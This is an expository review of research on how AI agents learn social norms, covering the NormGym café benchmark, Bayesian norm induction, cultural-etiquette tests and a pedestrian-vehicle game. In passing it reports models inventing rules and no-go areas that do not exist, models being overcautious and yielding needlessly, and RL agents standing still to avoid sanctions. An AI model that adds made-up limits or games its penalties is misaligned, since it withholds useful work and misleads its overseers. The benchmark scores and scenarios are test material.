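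Suppose that 80 per cent of the group are punishers, but a rumour has made one member as pessimistic as if she had met two punishers and three non-punishers. She estimates the share of punishers at 2/5, expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from the next important case, and has reason to leave. If she first sees ten cases about dress, and eight of the bystanders are punishers, her estimate rises to 10/15, so she expects about +0.33 and stays. In simulations with groups of 100, groups with many silly rules survived false alarms better. They also collapsed faster when enforcement really had declined, which spared their members further losses. Both advantages depend on silly rules imposing little burden. When punishers had to give up 0.02 in every interaction to show that they would punish, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed first.

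Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn by trial and error while they forage. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison acts late, so agents have trouble connecting the harm to the berry. They got better at learning to avoid it when others punished anyone who ate it, because punishment follows much sooner than poisoning. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that an arbitrary taboo also improved results, though only in the middle stages of learning.

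### Fifty rules in a café

NormGym takes place on a grid laid out as a café, with a counter, chairs and three doors. It has six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and each belongs to one of three groups, identified by shirt colour. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to every agent. Agents can break it, but an offender is marked for one step with a red X that the others can see. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so there are violations for the newcomer to observe.

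The agent earns 10 points for each part of the errand. It loses 0.1 points for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each sanction, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole errand.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, a language model receives a picture and a description of the café, chooses a move, and writes down its current hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze this hypothesis and test it in six new episodes, three in the café with new starting positions and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a bank or a library. They arrange every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An agent achieves joint success only if it completes both parts of the errand without violating the norm. The table shows joint success rates in the café, in per cent, for the four families of norms.

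| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (best attempt per norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody leaves by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody moves on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 88 |
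| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt colour has its own exit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 67 |
| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 88.0 |

The errands were easy for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, but only 55.3 per cent of its tests were joint successes. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The norms the models learned carried over fairly well to other layouts, where Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent.

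Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, which gave about four attempts per norm. The researchers kept only the best result for each norm, because they wanted to know whether the tasks were solvable at all. The human score of 88.0 per cent therefore means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 41 per cent success rate would be enough to produce that score (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical person is better at this than Opus 5.

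Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents from scratch, with a million steps of practice for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of agent completed every errand in the café but broke the norm in 93 per cent of the tests. With penalties, it stood still for more than half its steps, apparently because this safely avoided sanctions, and reached only 10.7 per cent of its goals.

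### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' hypotheses improved most after the newcomer itself broke the norm. They improved less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all when others behaved acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesized that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this hypothesis without being sanctioned. The model dropped it only at step 96, after it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

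The human players said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. The difference matters in a care home, where a robot that learns only from its own violations would have to disturb residents to learn what it should avoid doing.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, they pointed out the newcomer's own sanctions in the text prompt but showed other agents' sanctions as marks in the picture. The models' memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps when the newcomer was sanctioned. A log that recorded every agent's sanctions in the same form would make the test fairer.

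The final hypotheses also included many rules that didn't exist. Of the rules Opus 5 wrote down, 43 per cent had no basis in the norm, and another 29 per cent repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and several no-go areas that weren't part of the norm. Such additions may do little harm in a test that counts only goals and violations, but an agent that avoided imaginary no-go areas in a crowded café would be a nuisance.

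To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was succeeding only by imitation, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents a meaningless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. Wynn and colleagues found that agents did copy habits along with the norm, but in a different task. A newcomer could read other agents' answers to exam questions only if its own messages followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If it didn't, the others wrote back "No response." Models that followed the norm better also copied more irrelevant habits. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave some agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast,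 copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues used only norms that the model could already learn perfectly. Also, a red X appears right after the offending move, while "No response." could refer to anything in the message.

Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm raised its accuracy at that task from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but its joint success in the full test stayed at 0. Training it both to judge others' moves and to choose its own raised joint success to 13.7 per cent, though its hypotheses still hardly changed in response to what other agents did. The researchers did not try the same training on larger models, which might gain more from it.

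### Keeping count of the evidence

A short calculation would have disposed of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken rule. Suppose an agent gives odds of 9 to 1 that a certain rule exists. If it does, people punish 80 per cent of violations, and if it doesn't, they punish none. An apparent violation that nobody punishes is then only 0.2 times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't, so

odds after n unpunished violations = 9 × 0.2ⁿ

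One unpunished violation reduces the odds to 1.8 (a probability of 64 per cent), two reduce them to 0.36 (26 per cent) and three to 0.072 (about 7 per cent). Even if people punished only 5 per cent of violations, 173 unpunished ones would cut the odds to about 1 in 800. In NormGym every violation draws a sanction, so one unpunished violation should be enough to rule out a norm. The formula assumes that each violation is independent evidence, but three violations by the manager, or three that nobody noticed, should count for less.

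Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn norms through updates of this kind. Their experiments leave out sanctions. The evidence comes instead from agents who seem to act against their own interests in a simulated orchard, where apples are the reward and grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. If someone walks past ripe apples on another agent's land, a rule against taking them is a better explanation than a lack of appetite. The newcomer assumes that everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own goals, and updates the probability of each candidate rule ν:

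P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

The learning agent started with 68 candidate rules, while the three experienced agents followed five. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier methods, which learn from sanctions by trial and error, took millions of steps.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) found that a model of this type predicted very well how people infer unstated norms from what others do. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and judged whom it applied to, using both the statistics of the sample and what they already knew about social groups.

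Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent learned too many rules. By the end of the 300 steps it had found 83 per cent of the real ones, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. It also gave one real rule an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, but they often failed because they had to run after the cleaner, and the agent couldn't tell a duty that people find hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist.

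The method also needs a list of candidate rules in advance and a good model of what everyone wants. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply the candidates. A system that counted the evidence for each rule a language model proposed would be unlikely to accept one with 173 counterexamples. It would still need a way to reject rules that nobody happens to break, which neither approach has so far.

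### When norms change

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their café is simpler than real life. The norm never changes, sanctions are immediate and public, and the other agents follow a script. The first two make learning easier. In an office, someone who leaves out an agenda may get a cool reply a week later, after doing many other things that might explain it.

Norms also go out of date. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, give the example of a vaccination requirement that outlives the pandemic. They propose watching for patterns of violations, since a single violation may be noise, and letting people and their agents test a norm with small, justified breaches. An agent that had learned only to avoid red crosses would never test a norm this way. An agent that keeps count of the evidence for a rule takes longer to notice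 that people have dropped it if it has already collected a lot of evidence.

The neighbours in NormGym follow a script, so they can't learn anything from the newcomer. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, all three agents were learners and there were no rules at first. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence that the rules were real, and the group settled on a shared set of norms, many of them silly. In the same way, an imaginary no-go area could become real if enough agents avoided it.

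Norms can disappear in such groups too. In another experiment, agents "died" after a fixed number of steps and novices replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a novice had few chances to see anyone fulfil it.

### Copying and selecting agents

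An agent may learn a community's norms and later lose them, because developers keep training models, copy those that do well and drop the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how this training and selection affect the tradeoff between completing a task and following a rule. In one example, an assistant must decide whether to share a document when the request may be urgent and the contents may be confidential.

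In the model, all copies of an agent face the same situation in each round. The environment rewards either the copies that complete the task or those that keep the rule, and only the rewarded copies reproduce. If the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of rounds, a single copy is most likely to succeed by always completing it. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards keeping the rule. The population grows fastest when 80 per cent of copies complete the task and 20 per cent keep the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

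An agent can find these proportions by counting. For each kind of situation, it completes the task with probability

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

where n is how often the situation has come up, k is how often the environment rewarded the task in it, and α and β express a starting assumption. When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. With enough experience, f approaches the rate at which people reward the task, and falls towards 0 where they never do. An agent that instead gives the task and the rule fixed weights will share even the most confidential document if the request is urgent enough, unless its designer gives the task no weight at all.

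Suppose that α and β are both 1, and that people have rewarded discretion all 98 times the situation came up. The assistant then shares the document 1 per cent of the time. Its developers now train it in a sandbox that rewards only completed tasks. The assistant takes 98 rounds to start sharing the document half the time, so its long experience with people does offer protection. But after just ten rounds the rate is already 11/110, or 10 per cent. If the assistant counted only its 20 latest experiences, ten rounds would bring the rate to 50 per cent. Brennan and colleagues conclude more generally that deeper socialization takes proportionally longer to reverse, that violations can become common well before it is reversed, and that a short memory makes reversal easier.

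These results are about an idealised learner. Experiments with small neural networks also suggest that the training target and the retention of earlier experience matter, but the paper doesn't claim that language models work the same way. The model also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because the agent learns whatever the environment rewards. If the people who choose which agents to keep overlook quiet violations, they will keep agents that commit them.

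When a single violation could end a deployment, Brennan and colleagues consider building in a prohibition that no later training can undo. Training in the sandbox then can't weaken the rule, but if the designers got the rule wrong, the people who work with the agent can't teach it a better one.

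## Conversations in five cultures: learning manners from repeated meetings

NormGym used invented rules, but other tests measure what language models have learned about real ones from their training text, usually by asking what is polite in different places. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used some 2,600 short stories, written by GPT-4 and based on the etiquette of 75 countries, and asked models whether a character had behaved acceptably. In one story, a dinner guest clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. This is a mistake in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows that there was plenty. GPT-4 judged 88 per cent of the stories correctly when the prompt contained the rule, but no model got more than 56 per cent right when the prompt named only the country.

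The rules came from the Cultural Atlas, a website set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the dominant narrative in each country. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) instead collected about 23,000 descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit, and recorded how much commenters agreed about each one. The TikTok descriptions come from English comments on posts tagged as culture shock or cultural difference, so they probably favour customs that people find unusual.

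### Knowing and doing

A right answer to such a question is weak evidence of how a model will behave, partly because the question itself signals that manners are at stake. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureForest*, asked the same questions in several forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right behaviour out of four options 96 per cent of the time, but when it had to judge each option separately, it got all four right in only 51 per cent of cases. The drop is less severe than it looks, because a model that judged each option correctly 84 per cent of the time would get all four right only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). In open answers, models hardly ever broke a norm, but when the norm was strict, most of the leading models wrote nothing relevant to it about a third of the time.

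He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. They asked models directly about taboos, such as giving a man a green hat in China, where it implies that his wife is unfaithful. They then hid the same taboos in harmless-looking requests. In English, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised the taboo but went along with breaking it in 68 per cent of cases.

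Persian *taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers they would like to accept and make offers they expect others to decline. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger to be his guest, and the passenger should insist on paying. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers the chief executive a cup, declining would be disrespectful. A rule such as "always refuse first" fails in cases like this, and Iranians learn the exceptions over years of practice.

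Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five models on 450 such scenes. Where taarof was expected, the models replied appropriately in 34 to 42 per cent of cases. Native Persian speakers managed 82 per cent, people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language 60 per cent, and people with no Iranian background 42 per cent. A standard classifier rated 84 per cent of one model's replies as polite, but only 42 per cent of them were what an Iranian would expect.

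The models, all from 2024, had more knowledge than their initial scores showed. Writing the scenes in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37 to 69 per cent. Twelve worked examples raised Llama 3's from 37 to 58 per cent, and training on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79. The models gave some correct replies for the wrong reasons. For example, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner and explained that men customarily pay, but taarof requires both sexes to insist.

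Each of these scenes ended after a single reply, so a model that accepted the free taxi ride never saw the driver's face fall.

### A freight contract in Hastings

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) presents a closed simulation in which one language model (the learner) has to obtain something from another (the partner), which reacts to the learner. The 1,264 scenarios are set in China (114), France (216), Japan (359), New Zealand (333) and Saudi Arabia (242). Google's Gemini wrote them around norms from CultureBank and CultureForest, and CultureForest took its norms from the Cultural Atlas.

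In one scenario, the learner manages an orchard and wants a long-term freight and cold-storage contract. The partner, Stacey Wilson, is a logistics director with a warm, easygoing manner who meets the learner in a converted packing shed outside Hastings, New Zealand. Three norms apply: people are direct about what they expect however casual the meeting seems, they appeal to common sense, and they don't reopen agreed terms. If the learner takes Wilson's tone as permission to be vague about the business, she turns the proposal down.

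The partner has the norms in its instructions and must refuse unless the learner has followed all of them. It may not explain or correct anything, and can only react as a person might, by growing cold, changing the subject or saying no. A refusal is a sanction, like NormGym's red X, but it is harder to interpret.

After at most four turns, a judge compares the transcript with the list of norms. It gives 1 if the learner showed all of them, 0 if some were missing, and −1 if the learner committed any faux pas. Winning the contract doesn't affect the score. The average score is the share of full successes minus the share of violations, so 0.34 means successes outnumbered violations by 34 per hundred sessions. Four turns of one or two sentences leave little room to show every norm, and some norms are awkward to demonstrate at all, such as not reopening an agreement when none has been reached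 yet.

### Three ways to learn

Liu and colleagues compared a plain model with three methods. None of them changes the model itself.

With *situational reasoning*, before each reply the learner writes one sentence about the conversation, its goal and the norms that might apply. It keeps nothing from one session to the next. In the packing shed, it might note that Stacey sounds relaxed and a joke would suit, and then make the same mistake in the next meeting.

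With *belief-desire memory*, the learner keeps a record of what the partner believes, wants and intends to do next. At each turn, it updates the record only if her latest remark gives direct evidence. After Stacey's first cool reply, for example, it might record that she wants firm figures. It drops the intentions when the session ends but saves the beliefs and desires in a long-term store. Liu and colleagues adapted this method from *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

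With *norm memory*, the learner waits until the session ends, then rereads the whole transcript along with the change in its score. It identifies what happened, then why it mattered, and then draws a general rule. If the score fell, it has to name the expectation it breached. It stores the rule with a description of the setting, and may revise older rules based on the new session. A rule from the packing shed might be that a friendly tone doesn't excuse a vague proposal.

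Before a new session, both kinds of memory retrieve notes from the two most similar past sessions and add them to the learner's instructions.

### Scores, new scenarios and other languages

The learners were six small open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each model went through 50 scenarios per culture three times, in random order. The table shows average scores across the five cultures. For the two memory methods, the scores come from the second and third encounters with each scenario.

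| Learner | Plain model | Situational reasoning | Belief-desire memory | Norm memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Norm memory scored highest for all six models and was the only method with a statistically significant gain for each. Belief-desire memory made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues think a learner that updates its memory at every turn stores too much noise. But access to feedback may matter as much. Norm memory writes its notes after the session, when the judge's score is available, while belief-desire memory makes most of its updates before then. Running norm memory without the score would separate the two explanations.

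Every model scored highest for New Zealand under every method, and nearly all the lowest scores were for China and Japan. Liu and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data. New Zealand's norms may also be easier to follow, since being direct and appealing to common sense is close to what an assistant already does.

Most of the improvement came at the second meeting, and a third did not reliably add to it. In a longer run, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 0.21 at the first meeting to 0.35 at the fifth. These repeated meetings are more alike than real ones, since the partner, setting and goal stay the same. The first set of notes the learner retrieves also always comes from the same scenario.

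Scenarios the learner has never seen are therefore the better test. In these, notes from the earlier sessions raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12, compared with 0.21 in repeated scenarios. Qwen3-8B gained 0.06 in new scenarios and 0.18 in repeated ones, with no improvement in Saudi Arabia. Roughly a third to a half of the benefit carried over to new scenarios, and the rest seems to have come from remembering a particular meeting.

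The method also worked when the two models held the conversations in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, although the setting description and the judge's instructions stayed in English. Norm memory raised Gemma4-E4B's average from 0.12 to 0.33. The model's best result was in Arabic, where its score rose from 0.25 to 0.54. Qwen3-8B improved only from −0.15 to −0.06.

To test whether the notes only help a model recall what it learned in training about countries such as Japan or France, Liu and colleagues reversed 15 norms by hand. In one scenario, for example, a partner of unknown culture expected people to defer to children rather than to their elders. Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with it. Fifteen scenarios are few, and a score just below zero doesn't show mastery, but the model can't have learned these norms from books about any country.

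The notes usually cover the right topic but sometimes miss the norm itself. One Japanese norm is that the host commonly gives a short welcome speech before anyone discusses business. Gemma4-E4B wrote in its note that respect for the host's pace comes before eagerness to start. This is sensible advice for a guest, but a learner with only this note would not know to give a speech when hosting.

A model can also have the right note and fail to act on it. Gemma4-E2B's notes were about as close to the real norms as those of the larger Gemma4-E4B, but it scored less than half as well. Ye and colleagues found something similar in the smallest models they tested, which judged behaviour no better when they had the relevant norms than when they didn't. Larger models didn't always do better, though, as Qwen3-4B slightly outperformed Qwen3-8B.

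The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these learners. The one larger learner that Liu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.18 without memory, which was much better than Qwen3-8B did with the best memory. With memory, Qwen3-32B's score rose to 0.31.

### A culture or one model's picture of it

One model, Gemma4-31B, played every partner and then judged the sessions. Liu and colleagues showed 100 scenarios to people from the culture concerned, who found 96 per cent plausible and 90 per cent free of stereotyping. Most complaints were about the roles given to Japanese women. If the sample is representative, about 125 of the 1,264 scenarios contain a noticeable stereotype. Two human evaluators also reviewed 60 of the judge's verdicts and accepted 92 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when Qwen3-32B was partner and judge. In 8 per cent of a sample of successful sessions,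 the partner had revealed a norm, either by stating it or by describing the learner as doing something polite that the learner had not done.

These checks make it likely that the scores reflect the lists of norms, but they can't show that a businesswoman in Osaka would have reacted as Gemma did. If Gemma's version of New Zealand humour is slightly wrong, the partner will still reward it and the judge will still approve. The two Gemma learners also gained the most from norm memory, possibly because they share habits with a partner from the same model family. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's writing style may also have favoured the Gemma learners, but point out that the other families improved too.

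Simulated people are an uncertain substitute for real ones, even in the United States, where models should know people best. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents there did worse with simulated users than with real ones on the hardest tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Using a single judge for several cultures is also risky. In *CuBEs* (2026), annotators from 12 cultures answered 11 questions about how to evaluate a model's behaviour. They were unanimous on one question and gave opposite answers on four. Model judges agreed with people most in the cultures where people agreed with each other.

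*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives the strongest reason for doubt. The researchers asked four frontier models to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday situations, such as laughing or kissing in various places, and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about which behaviors matched the survey only weakly, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. None of the four reproduced the surveyed difference between Saudi Arabia and Algeria, even when prompted in Arabic.

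A partner given only a Saudi identity would therefore be a poor teacher of Saudi manners. Liu and colleagues also give their partner written norms, which helps, but the model still has to fill in details such as how much small talk is enough or how a polite refusal sounds. The norms are also slanted by their sources, a guide for Australians and comments on social media. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that culture is something people do, and that a system trained on statements about a culture can learn only stereotypes. The sandbox partly meets this objection, because the learner does learn from conversation, though with a partner that is acting out such statements.

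The learner is therefore picking up how one model acts out a written list of rules. This is still good evidence that a small model can infer unstated rules from a few short conversations and a score, and use some of them elsewhere. Testing whether it can learn Japanese or French manners this way would require Japanese and French people as partners. An easier first step would be to use a partner and a judge from different model families.

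Real partners would also differ from one another. In the sandbox, every partner insists on the norms assigned to it, so the learner never meets a Japanese manager who finds the ritual with business cards tiresome. Country is a rough stand-in for culture, and an agent that learned only from such partners would apply the ritual to everyone. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, includes people who follow a norm of their culture and people who reject it. It combines a model's success rates with the two groups in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. A model that adapts correctly to 90 per cent of the followers but only 10 per cent of the rejecters gets

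2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

The same model could score near the top in the sandbox. Norm memory could in principle record that a certain manager prefers to skip exchanging business cards. But it organizes its notes by setting, so it might also retrieve that note for the next manager, who may expect to be offered a card with both hands.

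## Pedestrian and vehicle: making tacit rules of the road explicit

When a pedestrian and a driver approach the same spot on a street without traffic lights, they have less time to consider each response than people in a conversation do. Both keep moving, and each may react to the other several times within a few seconds. They usually settle who goes first without speaking, though few people could state the rule they followed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, looked for such rules in recordings of people, expressed them as numbers and gave them to AI agents.

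The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built a computer game for two players. One controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross at a right angle. The players can only speed up or slow down, and a game lasts about six seconds.

Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 per second while changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever gets across first earns another 50. If the two collide, they lose all of these points, and the vehicle's player scores −100 and the pedestrian's player −150.

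Suppose both are ten seconds from the crossing point at their starting speeds. If the vehicle accelerates for one second and the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed, the vehicle is across after about six seconds. Its player scores 50 − 17 + 50 = 83 and the pedestrian's scores 50, for a total of 133. If both accelerate for one second, they collide at the crossing point and score −250 together. They also collide if neither acts. The pair therefore does best when exactly one of them acts.

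Ninety-six adults played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. This produced 3,456 games between people. Pay depended on final rank, with the top rank earning twice as much as the bottom, which may have made players more competitive than people on a real street.

### Language models at the crossing

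Language models answer too slowly to play this game live, so Yang and colleagues tested them on 6,924 moments from the recordings, divided equally among moments when a player sped up, slowed down or kept a steady speed. At each one, a language model took over from that player for two seconds and chose a new target speed every half second. The other player's recorded movements continued unchanged and couldn't react to the model, so a longer test would have become unrealistic. A small neural network trained on the human games then estimated how likely a collision was and how likely the model's side was to go first.

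The researchers tested light, fast versions of five models, two from China (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) and three from the United States (GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). When given only a description of the game, four of the five models raised the risk of collision above the human level. Doubao improved its chance of going first, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama gained nothing from the extra risk. GPT was safer than the human players but yielded too often.

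The models behaved differently. DeepSeek kept a steady speed in two thirds of its decisions, twice as often as the people it replaced. Doubao slowed down in only a tenth of its decisions, while people did so in a third.

Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies that had worked in turn-based games. Asking a model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own changed very little. Telling it that it feared a collision more than it wanted to cross did reduce the risk, but made the models too cautious. Llama, for example, slowed down in 57 per cent of its decisions.

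### Three principles

To find out what the models lacked, Yang and colleagues sorted the human games by the pair's combined score. In the best games, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In average games, both accelerated before one gave way. In the worst games without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked. The researchers identified three principles that separate good games from bad ones.

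The first is outcome predictability, meaning that both players can see early on how the encounter will end. The small network estimates the probabilities of three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. The researchers measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it is 0.57. Entropy fell quickly in the best games but stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision. A total entropy of 5.27 over the course of a game roughly separates the best games from the rest. A game in which all three outcomes stayed equally likely would reach that total after 3.3 seconds. According to the model's prompt, a higher total means deadlock, and the model should then act decisively.

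The second principle, value alignment, requires one player to be willing to yield when the other is not. Psychologists use an angle called social value orientation to express how much weight people give to someone else's reward relative to their own. Zero degrees stands for pure self-interest and 90 for pure altruism. Yang and colleagues calculate it from the players' movements:

angle = arctan(reward to the other player / reward to oneself)

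A player's reward to themselves grows with their average speed so far and their current speed. The reward to the other player grows with that player's average speed so far. Pedestrian speeds count double because vehicles in the game are twice as fast.

Suppose the vehicle has so far averaged 0.7 metres per second more than the pedestrian on this scale. The vehicle is now going 1 metre per second faster than the average player, and the pedestrian 1 metre per second slower. The vehicle's angle is then about 10 degrees and the pedestrian's about 80. These sum to 90, so they are compatible, with the vehicle claiming priority and the pedestrian letting it pass. Now suppose both have averaged the same speed so far and are going 1 metre per second faster than average. Each has an angle of about 20 degrees, and the sum of 40 indicates that they are racing to go first. Two angles of 80 would mean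 each is waiting for the other.

One weakness of the formula is that the average speeds cancel out when the two angles are combined, so whether the sum is above or below 90 depends only on the players' current speeds. Two players who approach at average speed get 45 degrees each, which also adds up to 90, even if they are about to collide. The angle can't show motives either, so a pedestrian who slows down to look at a phone would count as an altruist.

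The third principle is advantage awareness, or recognising who is better placed to go first. In the recordings, this was usually the player who started closer or faster. From an even start, the vehicle went first more often, presumably because it had less to lose from a collision. The prompt's advice was therefore to accelerate at the start if the model had an advantage and otherwise to hold its speed. Later in the game, the model was to be more assertive as the vehicle and more willing to yield as the pedestrian.

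With all three principles in the prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower estimated risk of collision than the human players and about the same chance of going first. Doubao improved its chance of going first without exceeding the human level of risk. GPT was still more cautious than the human players, but less so than with the other prompts.

However, the prompt with the principles also listed the current angles and the accumulated entropy, while the others gave only positions, speeds, distances and arrival times. Calculating the entropy requires a network trained on thousands of human games. Yang and colleagues did not test a prompt with the angles and entropy but without the principles, so the benefit of the principles alone is unclear.

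### The live test

For a test with people, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Twenty-four adults who had not taken part before each played 72 games, 18 for each prompt. They believed they were sometimes playing each other, but their partner was always one of the networks.

The combined score of the version with the three principles was nearly four times that of the version with the plain prompt, and 43 per cent higher than that of pairs of people in the first experiment. The paper reports most results as ratios like these. Since people averaged 41.5 points against each other, the ratios imply roughly the following scores per game.

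| Agent's prompt | Agent | Human partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Predict the other player first | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Fear collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| (Two people) | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The plain prompt is a weak baseline. An instruction to fear collisions alone produced most of the fourfold improvement, and the agent given it also outscored pairs of people by about 28 per cent. The principles added another 12 per cent, which is a real gain but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

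The scoring also magnifies differences in safety. A pair that collides scores about 380 points less than a pair that crosses smoothly, so avoiding one collision in every ten or eleven games would account for the whole 36-point advantage over human pairs.

The three agents with some guidance earned similar amounts for themselves, between 46 and 51 points. But their human partners earned more than twice as much with the agent that followed the principles as with the one that predicted their moves. A developer who looked only at the agent's own score would hardly have noticed this difference.

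### Extracted, not discovered

Researchers compared good and bad games, chose three measures, set the thresholds and wrote the advice. Unlike the newcomers in NormGym, the agent was given the results of this work from the start. If players began to behave differently, someone would have to repeat the analysis.

Yang and colleagues argue that an agent could not have learned the principles by imitation. They trained four more networks on the human games and let all eight agents play each other, with 1,000 games for each pairing and role. None of the imitators matched the agent with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, which the researchers attribute to the lack of recoveries from a bad start in its training games. This is good evidence against plain imitation, but the study did not try inverse reinforcement learning, the method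 from the kitchen game.

The researchers also trained two agents by trial and error. The first was rewarded for its own success, and the second was also rewarded for following the principles. By the end of training, the second had an estimated collision risk of about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the first. However, the second agent's reward function also gave twice as much weight to avoiding collisions and added a bonus for the two players' combined prospects. Neither change is one of the three principles, and either could have made the agent safer.

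Versions of the agent without advantage awareness scored lower in games with copies of themselves, because two identical agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. They need some difference between them, such as which is closer, to settle who goes first. The same problem could arise between two cars running the same software.

It is also debatable whether the principles Yang and colleagues found are norms; they are closer to conventions. Players in the game could not reproach someone who pushed ahead, and the study measured which behaviour scored well, not which behaviour they thought was rude.

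### Other streets

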